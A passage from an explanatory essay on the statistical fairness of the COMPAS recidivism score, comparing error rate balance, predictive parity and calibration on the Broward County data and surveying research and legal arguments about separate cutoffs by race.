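| All high risk | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| 52% high risk, like known white reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| *Black defendants, for comparison* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

The white FPR never rises to 45%, and the white FNR never falls to 28%. The two gaps also can't both shrink, because the FPR gap narrows only if COMPAS labeled fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders high-risk, and the FNR gap narrows only if it labeled more than 52% of them high-risk. The middle row is the most natural guess, and there COMPAS does badly by both sides' standards, because the FPR gap is wider than the recorded one and the high-risk label is much less reliable for black defendants. The error gap would remain even if the difference in base rates came entirely from policing, so the impossibility theorem does not prove that the gap is a harmless by-product of different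 base rates.

The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated is fragile too. COMPAS comfortably passed a standard calibration test on recorded arrests, with a p-value of 0.49. But 20 unrecorded reoffenders among the 2,454 white defendants would make it fail in the worst case, where all 20 had a score of 8. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be unrecorded, it would take 30.

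Arrest records may hide more white reoffenders than black ones, but the evidence varies by type of crime. For drug crimes, there is good reason to think they do. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, though black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder and rape.

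Much of that difference came from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were black, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. Florida was not among the 16 states, and the COMPAS score in this dispute covers all reoffending, from drug possession to assault. The bias in the Broward arrests could therefore run in either direction, and ProPublica's data can't show which.

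### Do the records fit the question?

Even if the data recorded every offense, they would not quite match the decision that COMPAS informed in Broward. A judge at a release hearing needs to know what a defendant may do before trial, but, as Bao and colleagues point out, ProPublica's two-year window includes arrests made after the case had closed. The data also provide little information about people who stayed in jail, since they had no chance to reoffend. Coston (2026) raises the same objection in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, that a tool meant for all defendants is tested only on those who were released.

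Coston also asked whether COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts traits it is not supposed to measure. A common measure of prediction is how often a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% is chance. COMPAS reached 70% for rearrest, 69% for being under 25 and 68% for being black. Coston's formal test did not establish that the score predicts rearrest better than it predicts being under 25 or being black, though it came close for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Failing this test is inconclusive by design, so the result is not evidence that COMPAS really measures age or race. It leaves open how much the score adds to knowing that a defendant is young.

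Finding a better outcome to measure is difficult. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates, as more reliable. Bao and colleagues consider missed court dates flawed too, because people often miss court because of work schedules or transport, which vary with race and class.

Researchers still use the Broward data, often as a benchmark for new methods that have little to do with criminal justice. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (October 2026) tests its method on 5,278 black and white defendants chosen with ProPublica's filters. In its test set, 47.1% had reoffended. Barenstein's figure for black and white defendants was 47% before his correction and 38% after, so the 998 people he removed are probably still in the data.

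## Can the conflict be avoided, and if not, which criterion should give way?

Predictive parity and error rate balance conflict in a case like Broward's, so one of them must be given up. Chouldechova leaned towards giving up predictive parity, which can be done without giving up calibration. But equalising the error rates generally means treating some people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group, and people still disagree about whether that is fair.

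### Three options

The identity linking the four rates allows three ways to adjust a score, and Chouldechova sets them out at the end of her paper. A court can let the FNRs, the FPRs or the PPVs differ between groups and hold the other two equal. If white defendants' rates stay the same, the Broward counts give these results for black defendants.

| | Black FPR | Black FNR | Black PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
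| COMPAS at ProPublica's cutoff | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| Let the FNRs differ | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Let the FPRs differ | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| Let the PPVs differ | 23% | 48% | 70% |
| *White defendants, for comparison* | *23%* | *48%* | *59%* |

The first option, holding the PPV at 0.591 and matching the black FPR to the white one, raises the black FNR to around 0.7, which Chouldechova calls a substantial drop in accuracy. About 610 of the 1,901 black reoffenders would be labeled high-risk, down from 1,369. It is also an odd goal. Raising the cutoff for black defendants would normally raise their PPV, because the people still above it have higher scores, so a court could keep the PPV at 0.591 only by discarding some of the information in the score.

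The second option gives up less but leaves black non-reoffenders 1.63 times as likely as white ones to get the high-risk label. Chouldechova objects that both options may reduce the disparity among non-reoffenders while increasing it among reoffenders, or the reverse. Under the first option, for instance, 52% of white reoffenders but only 32% of black reoffenders would face the stricter penalty.

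She thought the third option might be preferable "at least in some cases". A court could use a score that lacks predictive parity to begin with, or keep the score and set a separate cutoff for each group. In December 2016 ProPublica reported that she had tried reinterpreting the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. The identity predicts almost the same figure. If black defendants had the white error rates,

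$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = 1.059 \times \frac{0.523}{0.235} = 2.36$$

which makes the PPV 70%. The remaining point may come from the scores themselves, because ten whole numbers can't match two error rates exactly.

The PPV goes up because fewer black defendants get the label. ProPublica called this a rise in "predictive accuracy", which makes it sound like an improvement with no downside. With an exact match, 384 fewer black non-reoffenders would get the label, but 375 more black reoffenders would be missed, so the total number of mistakes would hardly change. Anyone who accepts the estimates that a missed reoffender does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm should think this change does more harm than good. They could still equalize the error rates by lowering the cutoffs for both groups.

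Chouldechova told ProPublica that if the aim was equal outcomes, "you would have to treat people differently." Northpointe declined to comment on the research, and Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

Chouldechova did not think bad headlines were a reason to abandon risk scores. She pointed to a large literature in which data-driven tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and to studies of racial bias in human decisions. But she thought a tool's makers and users should demonstrate that it is free of the biases that could cause disparate impact in the setting where they plan to use it.

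### Keeping calibration while equalising the errors

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) show how to keep calibration. They require the score to be calibrated, but require equal error rates only for the high-risk and low-risk labels drawn from it.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a label has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups.

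| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 of 500 | 280 of 400 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 of 500 | 120 of 600 |
| Reoffending rate, high-risk label | 350 / 450 = 78% | 280 / 400 = 70% |
| Reoffending rate, low-risk label | 150 / 550 = 27% | 120 / 600 = 20% |

If each person's score equals the reoffending rate in their cell of the table, people in the first group score 0.78 or 0.27, and people in the second score 0.70 or 0.20. Every score matches the actual risk, so the scores are calibrated. A judge can apply one cutoff of 0.5 to everybody and get equal error rates. The PPVs still differ, at 78% and 70%, which is consistent with Chouldechova's theorem.

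The trick works only at some cutoffs. In each group, the reoffending rate must be at least as high as the cutoff among people labelled high risk, and below it among people labelled low risk. In the example, any cutoff above 0.27 and up to 0.70 will do. If c is the cutoff as a probability, and the lower and higher base rates are p with subscripts L and H, the condition becomes

$$\frac{1-FNR}{FPR} \ge \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-p_L}{p_L} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-FPR}{FNR} > \frac{1-c}{c} \times \frac{p_H}{1-p_H}$$

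The data must also be informative enough to reach those error rates in both groups, so more informative data can make a solution possible where there was none.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward data and eliminated the gaps in error rates while keeping the score calibrated. They scored the chance of *not* reoffending and used a cutoff of 0.54, equivalent to a 46% risk, to match ProPublica's line between low and medium scores. If both groups had the white error rates, 70% of black and 59% of white defendants labelled high risk would reoffend, compared with 40% and 29% of those labelled low risk. Any risk cutoff above 40% and up to 59% would then lie between the low-risk and high-risk rates for both groups, as the method requires.

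They gave no figure for the accuracy this lost on COMPAS, but they did for a lending example based on a US Census Bureau survey. Equalising the error rates between more and less educated applicants raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.542, or about 5%. The share of creditworthy applicants approved fell from 80% to 71% in the more educated group and rose from 66% to 71% in the less educated group. Also requiring calibration did not increase the loss further. By comparison, leaving out more than 1,000 variables on topics such as family structure and food security raised the loss to 0.591 and reduced approvals of creditworthy applicants in both groups.

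A calibrated score can still hide differences between people's records. In the worked example, everyone with the same group and label gets the same score, and that score reveals the person's group. On real data, the method also gives some people new scores at random. Two defendants with identical records could then get different labels by chance, and it would be hard to justify jailing one of them on that basis.

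### Settling for nearly equal rates

The conflict may be avoidable if the rates need only be close. Chouldechova considered letting the PPV for black defendants differ from the PPV for white defendants by up to 5, 10 or 12.5 percentage points, and found that even small tolerances allow many combinations of error rates. If both groups have the same FNR, the lowest possible FPR for black defendants is 31% with a tolerance of 5 points and 25% with 10. With 12.5 points, it can match the white defendants' FPR of 23%.

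Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed small gaps in all three rates at once. They counted the combinations of rates that satisfy the identity, in steps of one percentage point. Summed over all pairs of base rates, 3,640 combinations met the requirement of exact equality, and 199,314 met a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations when the base rates differed by less than 20 points. This is consistent with the limit that Kleinberg and colleagues proved for approximate fairness, because that limit restricts the rates only as the tolerance becomes very small.

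The base rates in the Broward file differ by only 12 points, and the gaps between the two groups in COMPAS's FPR, FNR and PPV can all be kept within 5 points. With white defendants' rates held fixed, this requires black defendants to have an FPR of about 28%, an FNR of 52% or 53% and a PPV of about 64%. Chouldechova's third option gives them an FPR of 23% and an FNR of 48%. Bringing the PPVs closer together would therefore mean at least 80 more false positives and at least 80 more false negatives among black defendants, with no clear benefit to anyone.

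Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, using a program that was given everyone's actual outcome and searched for a list of people that met the fairness constraints without lowering the PPV. Finding such a list shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the information available beforehand. Even with the outcomes, the program sometimes failed. For a German test taken by Ukrainian school leavers, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns, no list of any size met both requirements. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites these experiments as evidence that impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs, but they are weak evidence for that claim.

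Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. They represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures that difference along one direction, so a finite list leaves other directions unmeasured. If the groups' data differ at all, the model fails some criterion that isn't on the list, though it might be one nobody cares about. On the COMPAS data, satisfying just the two best-chosen criteria left differences too small to measure.

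Their bound on approximate fairness is more useful here. For a high-risk label, it says that in each group

$$|1-FNR-FPR| \le \frac{\text{gap in share labelled high risk} + \text{larger gap in error rates}}{\text{gap in base rates}}$$

The left side measures how well the label separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders. If both groups had the white error rates, it would be 0.288. Because the base rates differ by 0.121, the shares labelled high risk would then differ by exactly 3.5 points, the minimum the bound allows. Under COMPAS they differ by 24 points. The bound assumes two groups and a binary outcome. It does not involve PPVs, so its trade-off, between equal error rates and equal shares labelled high risk, differs from Chouldechova's.

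Smola and Smola also found, on COMPAS and two income datasets, that equalizing error rates reduced predictive signal only for the group that is easier to predict.

All these results treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead assume that people change their behaviour in anticipation of how a rule will classify them. Their method first randomises some labels to equalise the error rates, then adjusts the rewards or penalties attached to the labels until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal, so predictive parity and error rate balance can both hold. However, the same label may then carry a heavier penalty in one group than in the other.

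This approach suits tax audits better than release hearings. COMPAS scores a defendant before the two years in which a new arrest counts, so good behavior afterwards can't improve the score. A race-dependent penalty is also at least as hard to defend as a race-dependent cutoff.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

If there is no acceptable way to remove the conflict, the choice depends on which criterion better measures fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think neither is a good measure. In their view, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their group. The resulting error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. To equalise them, the court would have to detain some people below the threshold or release some above it.

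Hedden (2021), *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the same point with a thought experiment that doesn't involve crime or race. People hold coins with different known chances of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose coin has a better than even chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one room has ten coins with an 80% chance of heads and ten with a 20% chance, while another has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. The expected number of heads is ten in each room, so the base rates are equal. But the expected FPR and FNR are both 20% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the PPVs are 80% and 60%. The predictions are as good as anyone could make, and nobody seems to have been wronged. Hedden concludes that most statistical criteria, including equal error rates, are not necessary for fairness.

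The example counts just as much against predictive parity, so it does little to support Northpointe's position. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and say the impossibility theorems mainly show conflicts between flawed criteria.

Error rates can also improve for bad reasons. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey, notes that police could lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people who then get a low-risk label. In Broward, about 1,640 such arrests of black people would lower the black rate to the white level, but would not help the 805 black defendants already wrongly labelled high risk.

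Nobody knows a defendant's true risk, whereas the biases of the coins in Hedden's argument are known. A questionnaire may also be less informative about one group than another. We can't tell from unequal error rates alone whether this is the cause or the groups differ in how risk is distributed, but unequal rates are a reason to check. Critics of Hedden writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute concede that these criteria are not necessary for every system, but argue that the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems used today.

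The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave the fullest defence of looking at errors in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treats a difference between groups as grounds for suspicion, not as unfairness in itself. COMPAS made 1.5 false positives per false negative for black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. Equal error rates would reverse this gap. If black defendants had the white FPR and FNR, their ratio would drop to 0.46, because a larger share of them reoffended.

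Chouldechova's case rests on the extra punishment that a higher FPR can bring to people who would not have reoffended. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who had helped develop a definition of fairness based on equal error rates, told ProPublica that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". This is a strong reason to care about error rates when a high-risk label leads to jail, but a weak one when the label leads to help.

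It is less clear that the harm calls for equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses both comparative complaints, which depend on how others were treated, and non-comparative ones. A black defendant wrongly labelled high risk can complain that white defendants face this less often, and also that he should not be in jail. Labelling more white defendants who would not reoffend as high risk would answer only the first complaint, while a more accurate score could help with both.

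### Separate cutoffs for black and white defendants

Equalising the Broward error rates through separate cutoffs by race would move about 760 black defendants from high risk to low risk, and about half of them reoffended. The score is roughly calibrated, so white defendants with the same scores have about the same risk, but they would keep the high-risk label. They could fairly object that they were treated differently only because of their race. Reich and Vijaykumar's single cutoff would not remove this objection, because their method uses race to set the scores.

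The law is also an obstacle to separate cutoffs for black and white defendants. When the government classifies people by race, American courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored policy. Separate cutoffs are unlikely to survive that test after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. Hellman argues that the law restricts the use of race in algorithms less than many designers assume, but her argument is easier to accept when race is used to make predictions more accurate than when it is used to set different cutoffs.

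Courts have been more open to that use of sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved of gender-specific risk tools because they are more accurate, though it did not rule on equal protection. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that fewer than half of women in Broward with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A separate scale for women corrects this overestimate of their risk, but the estimates for black and white defendants are already about right, and separate cutoffs would override them.

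One argument for separate cutoffs does not depend on error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one. Suppose preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a white defendant does harm. If detaining a black defendant does 20% more harm, the cutoffs should be 50% for white defendants and 60% for black defendants. Most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, so the same communities would get much of the benefit of fewer detentions and suffer much of the harm of more crime. A court that accepted this reasoning would have to defend its estimate of the harm, and the resulting error rates would not necessarily be equal.
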